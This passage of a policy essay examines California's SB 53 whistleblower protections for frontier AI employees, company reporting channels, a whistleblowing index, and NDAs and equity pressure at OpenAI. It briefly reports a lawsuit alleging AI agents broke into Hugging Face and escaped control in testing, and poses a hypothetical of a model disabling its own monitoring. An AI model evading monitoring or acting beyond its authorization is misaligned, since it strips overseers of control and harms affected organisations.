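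A lawsuit in a San Francisco court may show whether older law can fill this gap. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also calls OpenAI's conduct a "public nuisance" and wants the company to give up any profits from it. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53.

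Both legal theories are broad. A California court can find a business practice unfair even if no other statute forbids it. Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety, and California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was harmful. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

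If Bonta wins, the Attorney General will be able to act on some of the dangers employees report, even when the company has followed its own safety framework. Acting against a model that has not yet been released or hurt anyone would still be harder. Bonta sued after the models broke into a real company, almost four months after OpenAI announced the break-in. An evaluator whose company plans to release a model next week needs an official who can judge the evidence within days and is willing to ask a court for an emergency order.

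The suit also suggests what an employee could contribute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. But Bonta wrote that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. The engineers who ran those tests would know which incidents were serious and how managers responded.

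### Federal agencies, Congress and the press

SB 53 does not define "federal authority". A court that construes the act liberally should accept a report to any federal agency. A developer might argue that the phrase covers only an agency with power over the danger in question. However, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so this reading would leave covered employees with almost no federal authority to report to.

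An employee still has to choose an authority that can act on the report. According to Merken and Scarcella, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which could include hiding known dangers or exaggerating safeguards, and the Justice Department could try to use fraud or computer-crime laws against a company that recklessly allowed an AI system to commit what would be a crime. If the danger also makes a company's statements to investors misleading, the SEC is a good choice, because reporting a securities violation to the SEC brings the employee under Dodd-Frank as well. The FBI is the obvious recipient for a report of an attack that may be about to happen.

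Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of the act strongly suggests California's, since the official who receives covered employees' reports must summarize them for the state Legislature and governor. The answer matters little, because the United States Attorney General is a federal authority anyway.

Congress is much less certain to count as an "authority". Sarbanes-Oxley lists members and committees of Congress separately from federal agencies. A developer would argue that California's drafters could have done the same, and that a single representative has no authority over a company. The employee could answer that "authority" is a wider word than "agency", and that Congress can compel testimony. The employee's case would be strongest for a report to a committee that has opened an inquiry, and weakest for an email to one member's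 office. If the information reveals a violation, section 1102.5 separately protects giving it to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing.

Until a court rules on this, an employee who wants Congress to know about a danger that breaks no law would be safer reporting it to the Attorney General and asking the office to forward it, which SB 53 allows. The same caution applies to California legislators. The whistleblower chapter does not list them as recipients, so it would not protect an employee who reported such a danger to them.

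SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers who go to the press, even when people are in imminent danger. A serious argument for this limit is that a report about a pathogen may contain the details that make the model dangerous, and officials can keep those details secret in a way that newspaper readers cannot. However, if the Attorney General's office has been silent for a month and the model's release is a week away, an evaluator can try a federal agency but has no protected way to warn the public. The Right to Warn letter called for protection in this situation. To add it, California would first need to set a deadline for officials to respond, because otherwise nobody could tell when the official process had failed.

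### The first year

Little is public about how the state handles employees' reports. Neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have published guidance for employees of AI developers or a count of the reports those employees have made. Gray and Noveroske, writing for the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system for companies and was giving contact details on its website in the meantime.

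The Attorney General's office has been more active in enforcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena announcement also describes a broader effort to monitor AI companies' compliance with California law. In an interview, Bonta called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

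The best-known complaints that year came from outside the companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. Outsiders can notice that a document is missing, but only an insider would know whether the company did the assessment and what it found. Some insiders may well have reported to the state without the public knowing, since the law keeps such reports out of public view.

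The other open question is whether the two offices have the expertise they need. The Institute for Law & AI urged both to get specialist help and to work closely together. The list of contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, shows a small sign of progress. Michael Chen, a member of its writing group, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. But the list also shows that the state is competing with AI companies for such people. Another member of the group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI.

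The Carnegie study describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the companies' claims. According to the study, the triage of incident information is one of the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. Employees matter to this plan because most of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves. But employees' reports can help verify the companies' claims only if they are read by someone who can tell an alarming test result from a routine one.

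From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized, aggregated summary of covered employees' reports. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The Attorney General's summary will be incomplete because it only has to include reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It need not count a recruiter's report of a violation or an evaluator's report to the FBI. If only two or three reports have been made, the office may have to leave out nearly all detail to avoid identifying the people who made them.

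### How the SEC handles tips

The SEC's Office of the Whistleblower, which opened in 2011, has a much more developed process for receiving reports. Whistleblowers fill in a standard form, usually online, describing what happened, how they know and what documents they have, and they receive a submission number. Specialists in the enforcement division then send the specific and credible tips to investigators, add others to open cases, and refer some to other agencies.

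Federal law forbids the SEC to disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity. The law makes exceptions, such as when the SEC must give the information to a defendant in a public proceeding, but the duty does not end after an initial review. Whistleblowers can report anonymously and still qualify for the SEC's cash awards if they act through a lawyer.

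The SEC's whistleblower office received about 3,000 tips in its first full fiscal year, 2012, and nearly 25,000 in 2024. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, so everyone else sent fewer than 11,000. Even so, the SEC needs a large staff to find the tips worth investigating, and its enforcement division had more than a thousand people in 2024.

California does not need an operation that large, because covered employees are a small group at a handful of companies and may send the Attorney General only a few reports a year. The office needs a few people who can understand a technical report quickly and know where to get advice on biology or computer security. It could also adapt the SEC's standard form, adding questions about which model the report concerns, what the tests measured, who else has seen the results and when the company plans to release the model. The European Union's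 AI Office already has a reporting tool specifically for AI. The Attorney General could probably introduce a form, an acknowledgment and a stronger confidentiality policy without new legislation.

The SEC's other advantage is that it usually has the power to act on a correct tip, because its whistleblowers report possible violations of laws it enforces. This advantage is harder to copy. The Attorney General has it when an employee reports that a large developer has broken SB 53. To give the office equally clear power over a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, the Legislature would have to decide what a developer must do about such a danger.

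## Reporting inside the company

An evaluator who convinces the right manager may get a release postponed the same day, while the Attorney General has no clear power to postpone one. But that manager may also have set the release date. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees.

### What the channel must do

Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Covered employees may use it if they believe in good faith that their information indicates a violation of the transparency duties or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Every month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter,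 it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

Under the quarterly rule, a manager can't keep a complaint from the board indefinitely, and a director who has received a written warning will find it hard to claim ignorance later. But a company can test and release a model in much less than three months.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, section 1107.1(e) neither requires nor forbids the company to share it with that person. For example, if an evaluator accuses the chief executive of ordering a false risk summary, the other directors must receive the report, and any of them could forward it to the chief executive without violating that section.

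Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also give covered employees clear notice of their "rights and responsibilities". A developer that relies on a poster must also give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and one that sends yearly written notices must make sure each recipient acknowledges theirs. The act doesn't specifically require the notice to explain how to use the anonymous channel, but the right to use it comes from the same section, so a large developer's notice that left out the channel would arguably be incomplete.

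### Permission to report without protection

Some employees can use the channel even though the act does not protect them from retaliation. An employee needs only good faith to use it, but the ban on retaliation in section 1107.1(a) covers only employees who meet the "reasonable cause to believe" standard.

Suppose an evaluator reads a test log in which a model seems to have switched off its own monitoring, and immediately reports this through the channel. The evaluator hasn't opened the team's shared notes, where a colleague recorded that the monitoring software had crashed on its own. The evaluator is sincere and has used the channel properly, but a reasonable evaluator would probably have checked the notes first. If a manager works out who wrote the report and demotes the evaluator, the evaluator may have no claim under section 1107.1(a). Section 1102.5 applies the same "reasonable cause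 to believe" test.

The list of recipients may leave a second gap. Section 1107.1(a) protects an internal report to someone with authority over the employee or to another *covered employee* with authority to investigate. A compliance officer or company lawyer who runs the channel may be neither. A court would probably treat that person as a covered employee, since it must read the act liberally and someone who handles warnings about catastrophic risk is arguably "addressing" that risk. The gap affects only reports of a danger that breaks no law, because employees who report violations can also rely on section 1102.5, which accepts any colleague with authority to investigate.

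The legislature could close both gaps by protecting every good-faith report made through the channel. Until then, a careful employee might also send the report to their manager. That would remove doubt about whether it went to a recipient the law covers, but the employee would give up anonymity.

### Who could have written the report, and who reads it

The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will often be able to identify anonymous reporters, especially if they restrict the channel to covered employees. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

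A developer with 4,000 employees might open its reporting channel only to the 80 it considers covered. If ten of them work on biology, a report about a biology test must come from one of those ten, and a detail from a particular test run could narrow that to the two who were there. If the company opened the channel to all employees for every kind of complaint, using it would reveal nothing about the reporter's job, but the detail from the run would still point to the same two people. Leaving out that detail is safer for the reporter but makes the report harder to investigate.

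The company must send monthly updates even to people who report anonymously, so it also needs a way to reach them. Companies usually use a mailbox on an outside vendor's website, which the reporter opens with a case number.

In-house lawyers are a poor choice to receive employees' reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that they owe their duty to the company, not to the whistleblower, and that employees may stay silent if the legal department runs the channel. The same lawyers may later have to defend the company against the employee. Attorney-client privilege may also let the company withhold records of an investigation that its lawyers conducted, though not the underlying test results. An executive who might be the subject of a complaint would be an even worse choice. Lawyers still have to be involved, because somebody must decide whether the company had to report an incident to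 the state. A sensible arrangement would have an outside vendor receive the reports, technical staff from another team assess them, and a board committee oversee the process.

SB 53 requires none of this. It requires only that the process be "reasonable", and companies do not have to file a description of the channel with the state or publish one.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, is the most complete published by any leading AI developer. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which include any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. This coverage is far broader than SB 53's because it has no casualty threshold and is not limited to safety staff. The policy bans retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, help a colleague do so,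 or refuse to take part in misconduct.

However, the policy defines good faith as a *reasonable* belief, and it treats knowingly false reports as bad faith and unprotected. The evaluator who overlooked the crashed monitoring software fits neither description, and the policy doesn't specify what happens to a sincere but careless reporter.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, and it gives an update within 30 days of the report unless there are extenuating circumstances. For a safety concern, the Compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may escalate the concern to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation, and the section on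 safety concerns sets no deadline. SB 53 entitles a covered employee to monthly updates on an investigation even when the danger breaks no law, and it requires the company to send the report to directors whether or not Compliance thinks they need to see it. OpenAI may well do all this in practice, but an employee who read only the policy's section on safety concerns wouldn't know to expect it.

The policy is clearer about outside reporting. Employees may report to an authority without telling OpenAI, and the policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues" as well as for violations of SB 53.

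Anthropic has published only part of its internal reporting system. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, the public document covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies. The document is written for employees and board members, but research partners and evaluation organizations also seem able to use it. SB 53 does not protect those outsiders. An outside vendor, NAVEX, takes anonymous reports, which go to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

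Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that an update in February 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). Asking informally could help employees who want to check before they accuse anyone, since the jury instruction in *Mize-Kurzman* left mere inquiries unprotected. But it would help only if the company's ban on retaliation covers questions.

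The public documents are less clear about where an Anthropic employee should report a danger that the framework permits. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for safety suggestions, but it describes only the channel for framework violations as anonymous.

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct directs employees to a manager, human resources, an ethics team or the helpline of its parent company, Alphabet. According to Alphabet's helpline page, employees, temporary staff, vendors, contractors and interns can all make reports. The page's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as keeping someone out of client meetings. Alphabet also says there that it cannot contact anonymous reporters, so they have to check back for questions and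 monthly updates.

Google DeepMind described its internal policies more generously in answers published as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It said they cover safety concerns even when no rule has been broken, and that they protect former employees and suppliers.

Only Meta's personnel can read its main whistleblower policy, but the public code of conduct includes a summary. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and dangers from catastrophic risk. Its description closely follows the wording of SB 53. If Meta is a large frontier developer, as it very probably is, it should have had such a process since January 2026. Under the plan, every report will ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who are two of the people an employee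 is most likely to be complaining about.

xAI has published no policy, and did not answer the institute's 2026 survey. In its 2025 answers, it said that its policy covered violations of law, allowed anonymous reports without specifying technical measures to protect them, and protected outside reports only to a competent regulator. That was before SB 53 took effect. If xAI is now a large frontier developer and has not changed the policy, it falls short of the act, because employees must also be able to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

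Microsoft publishes its general code, the Standards of Business Conduct, which allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. Under the company's Frontier Governance Framework, concerns about AI governance go through the same reporting channels.

| Company | What is public | Who may report | Main recipients | Anonymous reports | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, interns, contractors and others providing services | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the Integrity Line | Yes, and the company can reply | Compliance may escalate to a board committee |
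| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, through an outside vendor | Promised in 2024 for complaints about that officer |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code and Alphabet's helpline page | Employees, temporary staff, vendors, contractors, interns | Manager, HR, ethics team or helpline | Yes, but the reporter must check back | A board member or committee, by its own account |
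| Meta | Code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, partners and suppliers, by its own account | Planned for AI: governance staff, Chief AI Officer, Director of Alignment and Risk | Planned for AI | None named in the AI plan |
| xAI | Nothing | Not stated | Manager, HR or Legal | Allowed, with no technical safeguards specified | None named |
| Microsoft | General code and AI framework | Employees | Manager, HR, Legal or compliance staff | Yes | No separate route for AI concerns |

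Employees of listed companies have one further route to the board, because Sarbanes-Oxley requires audit committees to accept anonymous employee complaints about accounting and auditing. The requirement does not extend to complaints about what a model can do.

An employee may not be able to enforce even a generous policy. AIWI warns that internal policies create no legal rights unless their terms provide for them, and that the at-will clauses in most American technology contracts usually leave the decision to management. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a pretraining researcher to report a danger that breaks no law. If OpenAI fired the researcher for doing so, SB 53 would give no remedy to someone who is not a covered employee, and a court might treat the policy as only a statement of intent.

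### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI's *AI Companies* argues, as one of its main points, that employees who want to know how their company treats whistleblowers may not want to be seen asking. It is the open call behind AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which several scholars and nonprofits have joined. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one insider wrote that asking about the procedures directly felt uncomfortable. A former insider reported that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. These few remarks don't show how common such fears are, but they explain why an employee might prefer to read the policy on a public website.

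The campaign sorts companies into three levels. At Level 0, a company reveals little more than that it has a policy. Level 1 requires the company to publish the full policy, including whom it covers, how investigations work, how long they take and how to appeal. At Level 2, the company also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints, and whether employees know about the channel and trust it. AIWI asks every AI company to reach at least Level 1. The campaign rates only openness, so a company could score well by publishing a bad policy.

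In AIWI's table of six companies, only OpenAI is at Level 1 and none is at Level 2. The table predates the document Anthropic published, but on a strict reading Anthropic would still fall short of Level 1 because its broader policy remains internal.

It is hard to know how much of this progress the campaign caused. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it expected to share more soon, and OpenAI's revision followed in January, the month SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's revised text refers to SB 53 by name, so the law probably accounts for at least some of the change. Drew suggests in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the two companies' moves could put pressure on others.

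AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their reporting procedures, because these contain no trade secrets. This is mostly right, but publication makes it easier to hold a company to its word. If a developer said its reporting channel was independent but forwarded every complaint to the head of the team concerned, employees and journalists could point out the discrepancy. The false description might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer to keep the policy vague or unpublished.

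### How the AI Safety Index scores whistleblowing

The Future of Life Institute assesses what the policies say as well as whether they are public. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, with AIWI supporting the research on policy quality. It scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of them drawn from an international standard for whistleblowing systems, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It then averaged the items within each of five categories, and the overall score is in effect the average of the five category scores.

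| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The index does not rate Microsoft but lists it among the large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. None of the nine AI companies earned a point for measuring whether its system works.

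The order of the top three deserves little weight. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy says the Integrity Line lets the company communicate with people who report anonymously. It also gave OpenAI 0 for protecting reports to outside safety bodies and regulators, although the policy protects reports to government agencies and names the hotline for catastrophic dangers. If both scores were 10, OpenAI's average would rise to 6.1, the highest.

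Google DeepMind's score has a different weakness, because much of it depends on what the company said about policies that outsiders cannot read. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also gives 0 wherever it has no information, so xAI's score partly reflects what the company did not disclose. The gap between xAI and the leading companies is still too wide to dismiss, and xAI's own answers described a narrow policy.

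A separate part of the index examines how companies have treated people who speak up. In the institute's view, Meta undermined a reasonable policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. The expert reviewers then grade each company's governance as a whole, including its legal structure, so the grades don't reflect whistleblowing alone. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

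### Inside first, or straight to the state

SB 53 lets covered employees report to the company or to the authorities. OpenAI's policy strongly encourages them to report internally first, and there are good reasons to do so. A colleague could clear up the report about the crashed monitoring software in ten minutes. The Attorney General's office would have to find an expert and ask the company for its logs, and by then a mistaken alarm might have become a formal inquiry. If the alarm were correct, the company could stop the test that evening. Reporting internally would also keep the details of a dangerous biological protocol among people who already had access to them.

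Most whistleblowers seem to report internally first. AIWI cites SEC figures from 2021 showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem inside their organizations.

The main objection to reporting internally is that the company has a stake in how the concern is resolved. If a delay would cost the company a large contract, a manager has a reason to find the evaluator's evidence unconvincing. An employee who reports internally also reveals what they know, which gives the company time to move them to other work or alter records before an investigator asks for them. AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that reporting internally doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation. It doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because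 internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if the risks were equal.

Whether it is better to report internally or to the Attorney General depends largely on what the employee is worried about. If the question is whether a test result is real, the people best able to answer it are usually colleagues. If managers already accept the result and are hiding it from the state, they would learn little from an internal report, and the employee has more reason to go directly to the Attorney General. An employee whose company plans to release a model next week can't wait for a monthly update, but can report to the company and the Attorney General on the same day.

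## Confidentiality agreements and the threat to equity

An employee who reports a danger to the Attorney General will often have to reveal something they promised to keep secret. AI companies commonly have employees sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and some have asked them to sign another agreement when they leave. A court may refuse to enforce these agreements against a whistleblower, but an employee who fears losing their savings may comply anyway.

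### Keeping secrets and withholding criticism

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), bars people from revealing a company's private information, whether or not it is embarrassing. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even if everything they say is already public. For example, an evaluator who tells a friend about an excellent unreleased test result breaks only the NDA. A former evaluator who uses only published documents to argue in a newspaper that the company neglects safety breaks only the non-disparagement agreement.

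AI companies have good reasons to use NDAs, since a competitor could copy their training methods and a terrorist could use some of their test results. A ban on criticism is harder to defend because it protects the company's reputation, not its secrets. Companies usually get employees to accept such a ban by offering severance pay they would not otherwise receive.

Either agreement can silence people even if no court would enforce it. In *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (March 2026), a publication of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, specialists explain that courts will probably not enforce very broad NDAs, but that employees may not know this and may be unable to afford a lawyer. Even good legal advice doesn't entirely remove the fear of losing equity. If a lawyer tells an employee with $2 million in shares that the company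 has only a 10 percent chance of taking them away, the expected loss from speaking is still $200,000, and the employee gains nothing personally by doing so.

Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with investigations, or had limited what they said, because of NDAs. Others had cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers. GAO spoke to four agencies and six organizations, so its findings show that NDAs sometimes obstruct investigators but not how often. The findings matter for AI employees because the FTC is an obvious place to report a developer's false claims about safety, but it has no power to protect anyone from retaliation.

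### The exit agreements at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to TIME, he stood to lose about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, but he remained free to criticize the company, and in June he signed the Right to Warn letter.

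The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces. The agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity. Equity vests when an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and employees generally regard vested shares as theirs, like salary already paid. OpenAI was therefore asking people to give up their right to criticize it in order to keep equity they had already earned.

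The next day, chief executive Sam Altman apologized. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper's second Vox article, on 22 May, cast doubt on whether the leadership had known as little as it claimed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation documents that allowed the holding company to cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and to decide who could sell shares. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, so Altman's signature does not establish what he knew.

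Piper also described how OpenAI pressured people to sign. In two cases, the company gave departing employees seven days to accept a complex agreement and resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, saying he would be unable to take part in future sales of its shares. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

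On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, also said that the company released them from their non-disparagement obligations unless these were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. That exception may explain why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the release of "a majority" of past employees rather than all.

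### The complaint to the SEC

The May reversal mainly concerned public criticism. That summer, anonymous whistleblowers accused OpenAI of also obstructing reports to the government. Their letter of 1 July 2024 to the chair of the SEC referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (ABC News). The complaint alleged that OpenAI had required employees to give up whistleblower awards and to get its permission before reporting problems to the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics*. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) notes that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and review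 its current efforts.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained the letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced (Grassley 2024). Any request for permission would suggest that employees thought they needed it, but the absence of requests would not show that nobody had been deterred from disclosing. A week later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) also asked Altman about protections for whistleblowers. Trahan was one of the two members of Congress who requested the GAO study.

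The SEC does not appear to have publicly brought a case against OpenAI over these agreements. This does not clear the company, since the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without announcing it. OpenAI's January 2026 policy no longer requires employees to tell the company before they report to an authority.

### Rule 21F-17

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication breaks the rule.

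The SEC can enforce the rule without finding anyone whom an agreement silenced. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a confidentiality statement warning that they could be disciplined or fired for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had stopped from coming forward, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it, but the company still paid $130,000. This approach is sensible because people silenced by an agreement are unlikely to tell the SEC about it.

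The rule also applies to unlisted companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required employees to waive whistleblower awards. The OpenAI complaint made a very similar allegation.

In fiscal year 2024, the SEC brought 11 cases against companies and individuals for impeding whistleblowers, more than in any earlier year, according to GAO. By November 2024, it had brought 32 in all. The largest penalty was $18 million, which J.P. Morgan Securities paid in January 2024 over agreements that let its clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency first. That is about 0.002 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in a recent share sale, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than fines for a leading AI developer.

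Of the four agencies GAO studied, only the SEC reported acting directly against restrictive NDAs. OSHA acts indirectly, by refusing to close a retaliation complaint if the settlement would stop the worker from reporting to the government. The FTC has published statements that such terms are unenforceable, but this helps only employees who hear about the statements.

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations. A company could comply by adding a sentence that exempts reports to the SEC and still forbid an evaluator from telling a health agency about a pathogen result.

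### What SB 53 forbids

SB 53 protects that evaluator's report. Under section 1107.1(a), as reproduced by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A company therefore breaks the law by making or entering into such a contract, even if it never enforces it. The ban on enforcement also covers contracts signed before 2026, so a company can no longer use them to stop a protected report.

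A separate clause, section 1107.1(b), forbids a frontier developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. Section 1102.5 already forbade rules and policies that prevent such disclosures, but it did not mention contracts. Under the new clause, a developer can no longer defend an individually signed agreement by arguing that it is neither a rule nor a policy. The clause also covers contracts that would stop a covered employee from reporting violations of other laws, such as those on consumer protection or wages.

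These provisions still leave room for dispute because they apply to contracts that "prevent" a disclosure, a narrower word than "impede" in the SEC's rule. An agreement might let an evaluator go to the Attorney General but require them to tell the company first. The developer could argue that this delays the report but does not prevent it. The evaluator could reply that many people will not report at all if they have to warn their employer, and the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally supports the evaluator's reading.

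Exit agreements raise a harder problem because they mostly restrict people who have already left. Since SB 53 may not cover former employees, a developer might argue that it is free to silence them. A court would probably reject this argument if the person signed while still a covered employee, because the contract would have applied to them while they were covered. The argument is stronger if the developer sends the agreement after the person's last day.

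### What companies can still keep secret

SB 53 does not ban NDAs or non-disparagement agreements, and companies can still use them against employees who go to the press. The table shows how each usually applies to a covered employee in California.

| What the employee does | Can an NDA forbid it? | Can a non-disparagement agreement forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, with reasonable cause | No | No |
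| Gives a journalist unpublished results showing a danger that breaks no law | Usually | Usually |
| Criticizes the company in public, using only published documents | No | Usually |
| Tells a friend about an excellent unreleased result | Usually | No |

According to GAO, California's Silenced No More Act has since 2022 prohibited separation agreements from including non-disparagement terms that would prevent people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The act also covers disclosures to people other than officials, so a former evaluator could rely on it when speaking to a journalist. It is less clear whether publishing a false risk summary counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace", and companies may still protect their trade secrets.

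A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An employee who gives a trade secret to a journalist can be sued even if they never signed an NDA. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity under trade-secret law to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, whom SB 53 leaves out. If a company's confidentiality agreement does not mention the immunity, the company cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the act from an employee who signed it.

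The immunity covers a disclosure only if it is made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who reports a model that is dangerous but legal therefore cannot count on it. SB 53 offers some help, because suing the evaluator over a protected disclosure would arguably be retaliation. But a court would have to decide whether a state law can block a federal trade-secret claim. An evaluator who also has grounds to suspect a violation, such as a breach of the company's safety framework, would be wise to explain them in the report.

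### How shares give an employer leverage

Employees of a listed company can normally sell their vested shares on the stock market. Employees of a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff or buys them itself. The company decides when to hold a tender offer and often who may take part. Barring someone from every future offer can therefore be almost as damaging as canceling their shares, yet the company can still truthfully say that it has never taken back anyone's equity.

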